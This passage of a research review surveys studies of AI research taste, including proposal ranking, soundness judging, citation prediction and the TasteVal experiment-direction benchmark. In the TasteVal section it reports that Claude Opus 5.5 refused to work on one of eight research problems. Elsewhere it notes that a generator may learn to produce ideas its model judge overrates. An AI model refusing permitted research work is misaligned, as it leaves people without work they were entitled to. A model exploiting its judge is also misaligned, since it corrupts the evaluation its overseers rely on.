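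### Asking safety researchers

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

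Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. Afterwards, preferences held with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. Discussion and strong confidence both seem to matter, since agreement was 59% for confident preferences without discussion and 49% for preferences after discussion regardless of confidence. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, so discussion did more than cancel out random errors. The 68% figure is based on only about 60 comparisons.

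Recordings of the discussions suggest why talking helped. In 17% of 129 disagreements, the main cause was that one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% it was that one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can correct both problems. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. Any tacit judgement probably lies in these last two groups, because experienced people can still disagree on such points after they understand each other.

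For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the test partly measures agreement with that person.

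Two researchers agree with each other 77% of the time, but a model could agree with the labels more often than that. Suppose experts share a view of each pair, and each researcher independently matches it with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.77 when q is about 0.87. A model that always matched the shared view would therefore agree with the labels about 87% of the time.

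The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% at its highest reasoning setting. That score alone is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 independent guessers would also score about 60% on 92 pairs. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the low reasoning setting to 60% at the highest, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored proposals one at a time. This makes luck alone a less likely explanation, but no other model improved in both formats.

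Part of the problem was that the models favoured proposals that better answered the research question that had prompted them. Both the models and the researchers had instructions not to judge proposals this way. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of pairs of proposals that answered different questions, but on only 31% of pairs that answered the same one. Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, but the effect is plausible because developers train these models to answer what people ask.

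Baig and colleagues also had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' choices closely followed their importance ratings, but those ratings hardly predicted the researchers' preferences (correlations of 0.07 to 0.23). The novelty ratings predicted those preferences much better (0.36 to 0.51) but had little connection with the models' choices. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, always choosing the proposal that a model rated as more novel would match the researchers about 65% to 72% of the time. This pattern comes from the same 92 pairs and might not hold for new ones, but it suggests that the models could detect something the researchers valued and gave it too little weight.

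Written instructions can correct some of this. Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' scoring guide and 60% with it. Adding examples of the researchers' past scores and comments raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Claude Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models often drew crude rules from the examples, for instance that one researcher disliked artificial training data.

Experts' opinions of machine-written proposals also vary widely. Baig and colleagues picked two of 40 proposals written by a language model and, in December 2025, entered them in a real selection round without telling the selectors. Nobody noticed that a model had written them, and one came 37th out of 74 and the other last.

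### A bias towards approval

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can reject proposals whose experiments could not properly test their claims. They took papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers score each paper for soundness, and kept those on which the reviewers largely agreed. They labelled papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more as sound and those with 2 or less as unsound, and dropped the rest. A language model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. This produced 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

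The labels are imperfect because the reviewers saw complete papers, including results that the models were not given. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The published scores imply that the two sets of labels agreed on about 260 of these, or 80%. In most of the disagreements, the researchers rejected a plan whose finished paper the reviewers had found sound. Only one researcher judged each plan, so the study does not measure how often experts would agree with each other.

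The table shows how often models approved proposals, using the reviewers' labels. The strict instructions told the models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong.

| Judge | Sound, ordinary instructions | Unsound, ordinary instructions | Sound, strict instructions | Unsound, strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 92% | 74% | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 72% | 66% | 28% |
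| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 99% | 98% | 76% | 61% |

With the researchers' labels, the models still approved 65% of unsound plans under ordinary instructions.

A filter this lenient raises the share of sound proposals only slightly. If half the proposals were sound, 55% of those the average model approved would be sound. Strict instructions would raise this to about 65%, but the model would then reject nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals.

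Some of the models' weakness comes from where they set the threshold for approval, which doesn't matter to a planner that only needs to rank proposals. If a judge's impressions of sound and unsound proposals follow normal distributions with equal spread, Claude Opus 4.6's approval rates under ordinary instructions imply that it could pick the sound proposal from a pair with one of each about 83% of the time. Ho and colleagues did not test pairs, so this is only an estimate. A closely related model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 55% on the safety proposals, but that task required deciding which of two workable projects is more valuable, which is probably harder than finding a flaw in an experimental design.

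Models do detect gross flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The unsound proposals that models approve presumably have subtler faults. Memory of the original papers does not seem to explain the leniency, because hiding method names changed the results by only about one percentage point. A program that compared each proposal with published research also approved 66% of unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

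### Learning from journal decisions

A few dozen examples in a prompt may be too few to convey a field's standards. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) instead fine-tuned models on thousands of past publication decisions. They sorted the journals of eight fields into four tiers by standing and reduced each article to a short pitch that gave its research question and theoretical argument but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. The models then had to predict the journal's tier from the pitch.

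Gong and colleagues think the publication record contains what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. Although reviewers often disagree about a single paper, thousands of their decisions together produce a fairly stable ranking of work. A model trained on enough of those decisions might learn standards that no single reviewer could state.

In management research, they compared the models with 48 journal editors and editorial board members on 120 pitches.

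| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Eleven models without fine-tuning, average | 31.1% |
| Individual experts, average | 36.2% |
| A model trained to reason before answering | 40.3% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The best model was small, with about 4 billion weights, and had learned from 4,479 articles. In the other fields, the best fine-tuned models scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. On the tenth of pitches where the models were most confident, they averaged 94.6% across the eight fields.

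The comparison with experts is less one-sided than it looks. About three experts rated each pitch, so each "majority" was tiny, and the 41.6% excludes 31 pitches on which they tied. The experts had no practice with such pitches and no feedback, and Kahneman and Klein count practice with feedback among the conditions for reliable intuition. They also did not see the methods and results on which journals base their decisions. If an editor thinks an idea is dull but a top journal published it, the test counts that as a mistake, even though the editor may be right about the idea.

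The gap between fine-tuned models and the others also shrinks when they compare two pitches instead of assigning each one to a tier. Asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% after. GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time without fine-tuning. These models could already rank pitches fairly well, so much of what fine-tuning taught was where a field draws the lines between tiers. Without fine-tuning, six of the eleven models never put any article in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the articles in one tier.

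Training a model directly on decisions worked much better than training it to reason its way to them. The same was true when models learned to predict which AI research ideas would win. The advantage of direct training here could be because the skill is partly tacit, or because the model matches topics and phrases to journals, which takes no reasoning either.

Gong and colleagues argue against this second explanation by pointing out that models without fine-tuning score near chance, although their training data probably covered the standing of the journals. But a model can detect a clue without having learned which tier it indicates, and fine-tuning would teach it that link. Journals specialise, so if one tier in psychology contains only a few journals, their usual subjects could reveal the tier. An accuracy of 85.5% from pitches with no methods or results makes this worth checking. A stricter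 test would use papers submitted to the same journal and ask the model which ones the journal accepted.

Two further experiments in management research give a rough idea of how much the models rely on wording and fashion. Gong and colleagues cut the pitches down to brief statements of the idea. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it kept about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3% and kept only about a quarter. The two models had evidently learned quite different things, even though they scored nearly the same on the full pitches.

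They also trained one model on articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same type of model trained on recent articles, so it lost about a third of the advantage over guessing. It put too many articles in the top tier, probably because the leading journals have become harder to get into. The older training set was also smaller, which may explain some of the loss. The result gives some support to Sourbut's claim that research taste goes out of date, though the model kept most of its advantage after a gap of at least five years.

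### Learning from citations

Citations are a much larger record of scientists' opinions. An early test in 2025 ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 read a short summary of each paper's main idea and chose between pairs of papers. The rankings from their choices had almost no relation to the citation ranking, even when the prompt described what the test rewarded. When Gemini could read each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking had a correlation of about 0.5 with the citation ranking, but those sections often discuss the results.

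Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, worked on a far larger scale, collecting 720,341 pairs of papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same specialised field and about the same date, but one had clearly more citations. They then trained models, called Scientific Judge, to predict from the titles, abstracts and dates which paper had more citations.

The best version was right on 82.7% of 1,000 new pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, only 11 pairs fewer. On papers from 2025, which were newer than the training data, the trained model scored 83.1%.

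These scores are much higher than those in the earlier test, partly because the task is easier. In the main test, the more cited paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. All 38 papers in the earlier test had at least 20 citations and covered one narrow subject, so they differed less from one another. Scientific Judge also reads abstracts, which usually report the findings, so it judges completed work rather than plans.

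Scientific Judge isn't given the authors' names, but it might still infer from an abstract that a paper came from a famous laboratory. Tong and colleagues checked this with 541 pairs of papers that shared a computer scientist as an author and came from the same three months and specialised field, and another 245 pairs on closely related topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in both sets, so prestige and broad topic cannot explain most of the gain.

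The trained model also did well on other measures of approval. It picked the paper with the better ICLR review scores 88.5% of the time, although each pair matched a paper from the top tenth with one from the bottom tenth. It picked the paper with more online attention, such as news stories and social media posts, 86.3% of the time. Online attention does not measure quality, so the model must have learned at least partly what gets noticed. Biology was largely missing from the training data, and on 160 pairs of biology papers, training raised accuracy only from 65.0% to 70.6%.

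Tong and colleagues then used Scientific Judge to train a generator, Scientific Thinker, which proposes a follow-up project for a given paper. Three other language models rated its ideas above those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. But when an ordinary model replaced Scientific Judge during training, the figure was 73.0%, so about three-quarters of the improvement over an even split did not depend on what Scientific Judge had learned from citations.

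Nobody carried out any of Scientific Thinker's ideas. A generator that learns to get high ratings from one language model may get them from others only because the models rate ideas similarly. It may also learn to produce the kind of idea that its judge overrates, as the optimizer's curse predicts.

### Turning experts' choices into advice

A fine-tuned model's judgement is as hard to inspect as an expert's. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to get a model to put expert judgement into words. They used real online conversations in which a primary-school pupil had made a mistake in mathematics. Each came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. GPT-4o read 320 of these conversations and wrote a guide to how the experts decide what to say.

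For comparison, Cho and colleagues used a three-step guide that other researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. They gave different guides to groups of about 90 people who had never tutored mathematics and asked them to reply to new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 on how useful and how caring they were.

| Guide | Novices' average score compared with experts' |
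|---|---|
| None | 0.84 lower |
| Written by GPT-4o without the conversations | 0.48 lower |
| Based on interviews with experts | 0.43 lower |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations | 0.09 higher |

The guide drawn from the conversations beat the others by a statistically clear margin, so the experts' replies contained something that helped novices. But about four-fifths of its advantage over the interview-based guide came from warmer replies, and usefulness did not clearly differ. The second step of the conversation-based guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. About 60% of the novices who had this guide opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% of those whose guide GPT-4o had written without the conversations.

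The experts had mentioned encouragement. The interview-based guide included it as one of ten options, so the guide may have lost because it was harder to follow. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can turn examples into clear advice, but weaker evidence that it found knowledge the experts could not express. Cho and colleagues also did not measure whether pupils learned more from the warmer replies.

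Other tests suggest that the guide contained more than advice on politeness. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, they were more useful with the guide drawn from conversations than with general advice for tutors. One to three conversations were too few to produce a good guide, and quality eventually levelled off as more were added. Eight people with tutoring experience ranked a sample of replies much as GPT-4o had, with a correlation of 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness.

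With a model, it can therefore take much less work to find useful knowledge in what experts do, provided the record includes what the experts were responding to, as these typed conversations did.

### Judgement or fashion?

Models that match experts' choices may have learned to judge which work is good, but they may also have learned which topics are popular and how papers in prestigious journals sound. The two are hard to separate because scientists often cite papers they find useful, able researchers tend to write well, and some fashions reflect discoveries that have made a topic more promising.

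Style and prestige alone do not easily explain some of the models' results so far. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 kept most of its advantage over guessing when it saw only brief statements of the ideas, and Scientific Judge improved even on pairs of papers that shared an author. However, GPT-4.1-nano's sharp drop in performance on shortened pitches, the weaker results with older training data and the success at predicting online attention suggest that the models also learned passing or superficial signs of approval.

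Rewriting proposals would help show whether a model judges the ideas or the writing. If it judges the ideas, its verdict should stay the same when an editor polishes a weak proposal or makes a strong one clumsy, but change when the editor quietly removes a necessary control. The flaws that Ho and colleagues planted were too obvious to test this properly.

Researchers could also train a model only on records from before scientists in a field changed their views, then ask it to rate papers that were ignored at the time but later found important. If the model had learned more than what was fashionable, it should rate at least some of these papers above similar ones that stayed forgotten, rather than rejecting them all. The evaluators would have to make sure that the training data contained nothing about the later discoveries.

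A third option is to compare papers that appeared in the same journal and have similar numbers of citations. Prestige and popularity are then little help in predicting which finding will hold up when another laboratory repeats the work, so a model that predicts this better than chance must be using something else.

The most direct test would focus on proposals about which the model and the experts disagree. Researchers would carry out both the model's choice and the experts' choice, and evaluators would assess the results without knowing who had chosen which. They would need to see finished projects because ratings of an idea can change once somebody has tried it.

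## Trials in which the chosen experiments are carried out

Two linked studies from Stanford University measured how much ratings change by following research ideas from written proposal to finished project.

### Research ideas before and after execution

In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in language processing to each write one idea for a new way of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or improve their mathematics. The ideas had to be small enough to carry out within three months.

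The AI's ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. It looked up related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. The same model then ranked the distinct ones by comparing them in pairs. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and in a small test experts could no longer tell which ones people had written.

Seventy-nine researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ideas (5.64 compared with 4.84) and slightly less feasible (6.34 compared with 6.61), though the difference in feasibility could be due to chance. Their overall scores barely correlated with feasibility (0.10) but correlated strongly with excitement (0.85). The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. When half of them picked the best and worst quarters of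 the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 72% for finished papers at a leading conference.

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning its source. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from AI. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing who had proposed the ideas. The table shows the average scores.

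| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The scores of the machine's ideas fell by more than those of the human ideas on all four measures, and the differences were statistically significant. The human ideas ended with higher scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects this lead could be due to chance. The machine's ideas therefore lost their advantage, but the study does not establish that they were worse.

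Some of the fall may also be due to luck. The 24 machine ideas had initially scored higher than the first study's machine ideas as a whole (5.4 overall, compared with 4.8), perhaps because they happened to get generous reviewers. That could explain about half a point of the two-point fall.

Impractical plans explain a little more of the fall. One machine proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six others called for people, often native speakers or other experts, to evaluate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Excluding those six projects barely changed the results. Si and colleagues attribute most of the fall to reviewers having more to judge after the experiments. Beforehand, many reviewers had assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they had the results, and they also noticed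 missing comparisons and high running costs.

### Why experts overrated the machine's ideas

Before anyone ran an experiment, the reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective than the researchers' ideas, scoring them 6.0 and 4.8 respectively. Their scores for the researchers' ideas were right on average, but those for the AI's ideas were almost two points too high.

One possible reason is that a language model can write a knowledgeable proposal without the work a person usually does first, such as discarding versions that would obviously fail. The optimizer's curse may also have contributed. Each person submitted one idea, while the machine submitted the winners from about 200. If the features that raised the scores from the machine's judge also raised the human reviewers' scores, the selection would favour ideas that looked better than they were. Si and colleagues did not test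 either explanation.

The reviewers were also poor at telling which ideas within each group would succeed. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after the experiments were carried out was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the machine's. Both figures are very uncertain because the groups were small, and the true one for the machine's ideas could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Still, there is no sign here that expert opinion could have picked the best projects in advance, which is a serious problem for tests that use such opinions as the right answers.

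The study used a 2024 model, and all the ideas concerned prompting. The results are therefore better evidence about how experts judge machine-written plans than about the plans current models would write.

### Directing experiments for 40 hours

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts the same eight problems in AI research. They measured judgement by comparing the quality of the solutions, without asking anyone to rate the judgement itself.

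The trials split the work between two roles to keep research judgement separate from programming skill. The Researcher, which is the model or person under test, decides what experiment to run and interprets the result. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports what happened, without suggesting what to try next. It isn't told whether the Researcher is a person. One monitoring program rejects experiment descriptions that are too vague or that specify code, and another checks the Coder's reports for advice and hidden scores.

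Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight problems secret so nobody can train a model on them, but they published a similar one. In it, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool is full of menus, spam and poor translations. The Coder trains a small language model on the chosen text, and the score measures how well the model predicts good-quality text in all nine languages. The Researcher sees a score on one set of test data after each experiment, but a second, hidden set determines the final result.

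Each run allowed 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip and up to 120 hours in total. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each problem. Some had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Jaffe and Sherburn paid the experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and did not let them use AI to design experiments. The best expert attempt on each problem became the standard for comparison.

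The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model ended its 40 hours at a score the expert had reached after 10, it is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine problems with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 8 and 0.5 on two problems give √(8 × 0.5) = 2. They compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 first and then convert the result, because a direct comparison with the expert would not count any improvement beyond the expert's best score.

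In the table, a final score of 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's result.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each problem | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
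| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient as the best experts, and the whole interval for its efficiency multiplier lies above 1. The interval is wide because multipliers varied greatly between problems, and Opus 5.5 has results for only seven of the eight problems because it refused to work on one. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

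The advantage in final score was much smaller, at 14%. Both figures can be right because scores usually rise slowly late in a run. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2, but it finishes only 10% higher. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the final score has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

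The comparison was demanding for the models in one way, since each model's average run was compared with the best of several experts. But the experts had to get used to working through a Coder. The monitor rejected about six of their experiments per run, mostly for leaving out details. It rejected only about one experiment every two runs for Opus 5.5. Rejections used no computing time, so they probably did the experts little harm. Separating the Researcher and Coder roles doesn't seem to have distorted the results either, since Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 as Researcher and 0.80 when it also wrote the code.

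### How the models and the experts worked

The experts seem to have handled random variation better. Training the same network twice gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. The strongest models still chose final versions that held up well on the hidden data, and did so better than most of the weaker models.

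Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 final solutions from 18 models by whether they followed a known recipe, combined known components, changed a component substantially, or included a component that nobody had published. It found no unpublished components in these solutions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' solutions contained none either. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined known components, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% changed a component substantially. The models' successful runs also tended to combine or change components, while their weak runs mostly adjusted settings.

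The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 rose with longer reasoning, from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. In another version, the model had to keep thinking while it waited for results, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This made it another 1.38 times as efficient, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, or no gain, and the runs cost 53% more. In that version, it often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment finished and listed the results that would make it stop early. It also searched the literature more widely.

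Ren and colleagues saw no clear gain from longer reasoning when models chose among training recipes without being able to try any. In TasteVal, a model can use longer reasoning to work out why the last experiment failed. Longer reasoning may therefore help more when the model keeps getting new results, as one would expect from Sourbut's account of research.

Jaffe and Sherburn also removed the visible score from four of the problems. The models knew a score existed but not how it worked, and they had to build their own tests. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither fall is statistically clear. The lower multipliers are probably too low, because the experts had worked with the score visible and would presumably also do worse without it. Opus 5.0 often built its tests from public data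 that resembled what it expected the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and the results often predicted the hidden score poorly.

In a last sub-study, Jaffe and Sherburn tested foresight by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the runs. For each prediction, the models had the experiment's description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next in that run. If scores usually moved by 0.10, a prediction that was off by 0.04 had an error of 0.4. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation made an average below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have an average error of roughly 0.4, about halfway between those two figures.

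Forecasting has improved slowly, by about 0.05 a year, while the compute multiplier has risen about 85-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5. The two measures use different scales, and a planner can choose well without predicting exact scores. But the contrast suggests that better forecasting is not the main reason models have become so much better at directing experiments.

### Research taste or optimisation?

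One objection to TasteVal is that it measures how well a Researcher can raise a score, which is only a small part of what scientists mean by taste. Somebody else has already chosen the problem, decided what counts as success and built a fast, reliable way to measure it. In many research projects, these are the hardest decisions.

*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what to pursue, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to pursue it. TasteVal measures only the tactical kind, and Jaffe and Sherburn largely accept this. They describe their subject as the experimental part of research taste, and think that models have progressed mainly by getting better at adjusting settings and adapting known methods. They also accept that their problems are far smaller and easier to check than most work at leading AI companies.

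The objection limits what the result means but doesn't account for it, because the experts worked towards the same score with the same Coder, and their solutions were also mostly combinations of known components. The best model did better than the experts at deciding which of many possible experiments should get the next three hours of computing. Laboratories employ experienced people to do this kind of pruning.

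A comparison with an automatic tuning program, which tries settings systematically but has no research experience or general knowledge, would help show how much judgement the problems require. If the program came close to the experts, the multiplier would mostly reflect patient adjustment of settings. Removing the score is another good test. The multipliers fell without it, which suggests that a ready-made measure of success matters a lot. In the test on AI safety proposals, which had no such measure, the best model agreed with experienced researchers on only 60% of pairs.

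### Choosing one program out of fifteen

TasteVal tests generating, judging and learning from results together. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, changed only the judge.

Foster and colleagues started with an existing research agent called AIRA-dojo, which builds machine-learning programs by trial and error. It takes the best program so far, asks a language model to change it, runs the new version and repeats. They had it generate 15 new versions at each step and run only one. A judge saw earlier programs and their scores, then chose which version to run by comparing the candidates in pairs in a knock-out tournament. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, generated and judged the candidates, so any gain had to come from the extra step of judging.

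The trials compared a judge that only read the candidates and reasoned about them with one that could first run pilot experiments of up to five minutes, such as training on less data or for a shorter time. Both worked on 20 published research problems, with 24 hours on one chip and ten runs per problem. A score of 0 equals the worst score any agent in the benchmark had obtained, and 1 equals the best published result when the benchmark appeared.

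| How the agent chose which candidate to run | Average score after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reasoning | 0.711 |
| By reasoning and pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best | 0.748 |

The last row is an upper limit rather than a practical method, because the researchers counted only the time that the chosen program took. Reasoning achieved about 42% of the possible gain over random choice, and pilot experiments raised this to about 70%. Both kinds of judge reached the random agent's final score after about 15 hours instead of 24. The agent that ran pilot experiments progressed more slowly at first because the pilots took some of its time.

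Both judges improved the agent's results modestly. For a randomly chosen problem, a run with either judge had about a 59% chance of beating a run without one, and the lower ends of the intervals were only just above 50%. These results come from one agent with one underlying model. The scores leave out the reasoning judge's thinking time, but Foster and colleagues estimate that including it would lower that judge's score only from 0.711 to 0.708.

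The benefit of a short trial is clearer in a separate test on 1,000 pairs of old programs. The judge had to pick the program that led to better results, either directly or through later versions. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each right on 65% to 67% of pairs by reasoning alone. When another model weighed all three sets of reasoning, accuracy rose to 69%. A judge that could run experiments for five minutes was right on 79% of pairs. Thirty minutes raised this to 83%, and four hours to only 84%.

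If a judge picks the better of two candidates 67% of the time, the best of 16 would win a knock-out tournament with probability 0.67⁴, or about 20%. If the judge is right 79% of the time, the probability is about 39%, compared with 6% for a random choice. The old pairs left out near-ties, so real choices would be harder.

Five minutes of direct experience with a program therefore helped the judge more than combining the reasoning of three leading models. But pilots were more reliable when they used all the training data rather than a sample, and they misled the judge when they left out a part of the training procedure that the full program depended on. An experienced engineer's knowledge of which shortcuts are safe would help here, and some of it could probably be written down as instructions for the judge.

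### Ranking experiments before any have run

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave models more freedom to choose the question. Each of six models read seven recent papers on language processing, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. For each paper, the model proposed five small experiments that could show whether a new direction deserved a larger study. It also set a threshold for each result to pass, estimated the probability of passing, and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were.

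A separate model then tried to carry out every experiment, including the ones ranked last, which provided evidence that planners usually lack about rejected options. Of the 415 experiments, 412 produced a result. Three auditor models judged whether each one was valid and how valuable it was.

The models proposed many reasonable experiments. The auditors and other model judges rated 194 of the 415 as sound, valuable and new, and judged that 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models were much less successful at picking their best experiments. Their first choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick from five. The experiment a model had written down first was the favourite almost as often. The models' ranking beat this simple rule by three percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15, so ranking may have added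 nothing.

In 47% of cases, the model's first choice was the experiment it had written first. Models also tended to write the more obvious experiments first. Kanke had the six models list follow-up experiments from the paper alone, and 61% of the experiments written first appeared on those lists, compared with 35% of those written fifth. The order in which a model wrote its experiments was thus already a rough ranking, and deliberate ranking afterwards changed it little.

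The probability estimates showed a similar pattern. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and a forecast of 0.7 for an experiment that passes scores 0.3², or 0.09. The models averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the average pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after seeing only the paper and the five descriptions, so reading the code and searching the literature had not measurably improved the first copy's forecasts of its own experiments. The design may partly explain this, because each description had to be complete enough for another model to carry out the experiment, so little useful knowledge could remain unwritten.

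Models made all these judgements of quality, and Kanke had no human researchers for comparison. Two of the three auditors were also among the models under test. In one check, the auditors caught eight of ten faults that another model had planted, and raised no objections to the ten originals. They agreed moderately well about how valuable an experiment was, but poorly about whether it had followed its description.

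The auditors may also share the rankers' preferences. They gave higher marks to obvious experiments and to those that passed their thresholds, and the ranking models favoured the same kinds. When the six models ranked experiments from their descriptions, they put an unusual experiment first less often than random picking would have. If that reflects a general bias against unusual plans, it resembles the chess network's tendency to rank winning sacrifices too low, and auditors with the same bias would not expose it.

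### Repeated feedback and single choices

Claude Opus 5.5 did better than human experts in TasteVal, but in rTaste the six models, including Opus 5.5, did not clearly choose better than a rule that takes the first experiment on the list. The main difference is that a Researcher in TasteVal proposes about 24 experiments and sees a score after each one, while a model in rTaste ranks the experiments once, before any results exist, and cannot revise the ranking. The Researcher loses a few hours to a bad choice but learns something from it.

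A planner with mediocre foresight can still do very well if it gets quick feedback and uses it properly. For example, if a quarter of a researcher's proposed changes improve the score and the researcher keeps only those, 24 experiments will produce about six improvements. The chance of finding none is 0.75²⁴, or about 0.1%. If the researcher had to choose one change in advance, the chance of failure would be 75%.

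Two other results fit this explanation. Removing the visible score in TasteVal roughly halved the models' multipliers. Foster and colleagues found that a five-minute pilot improved the choice more than additional reasoning did. Their agent is an intermediate case because it makes a blind choice among 15 candidates at every step but can use the scores of earlier programs.

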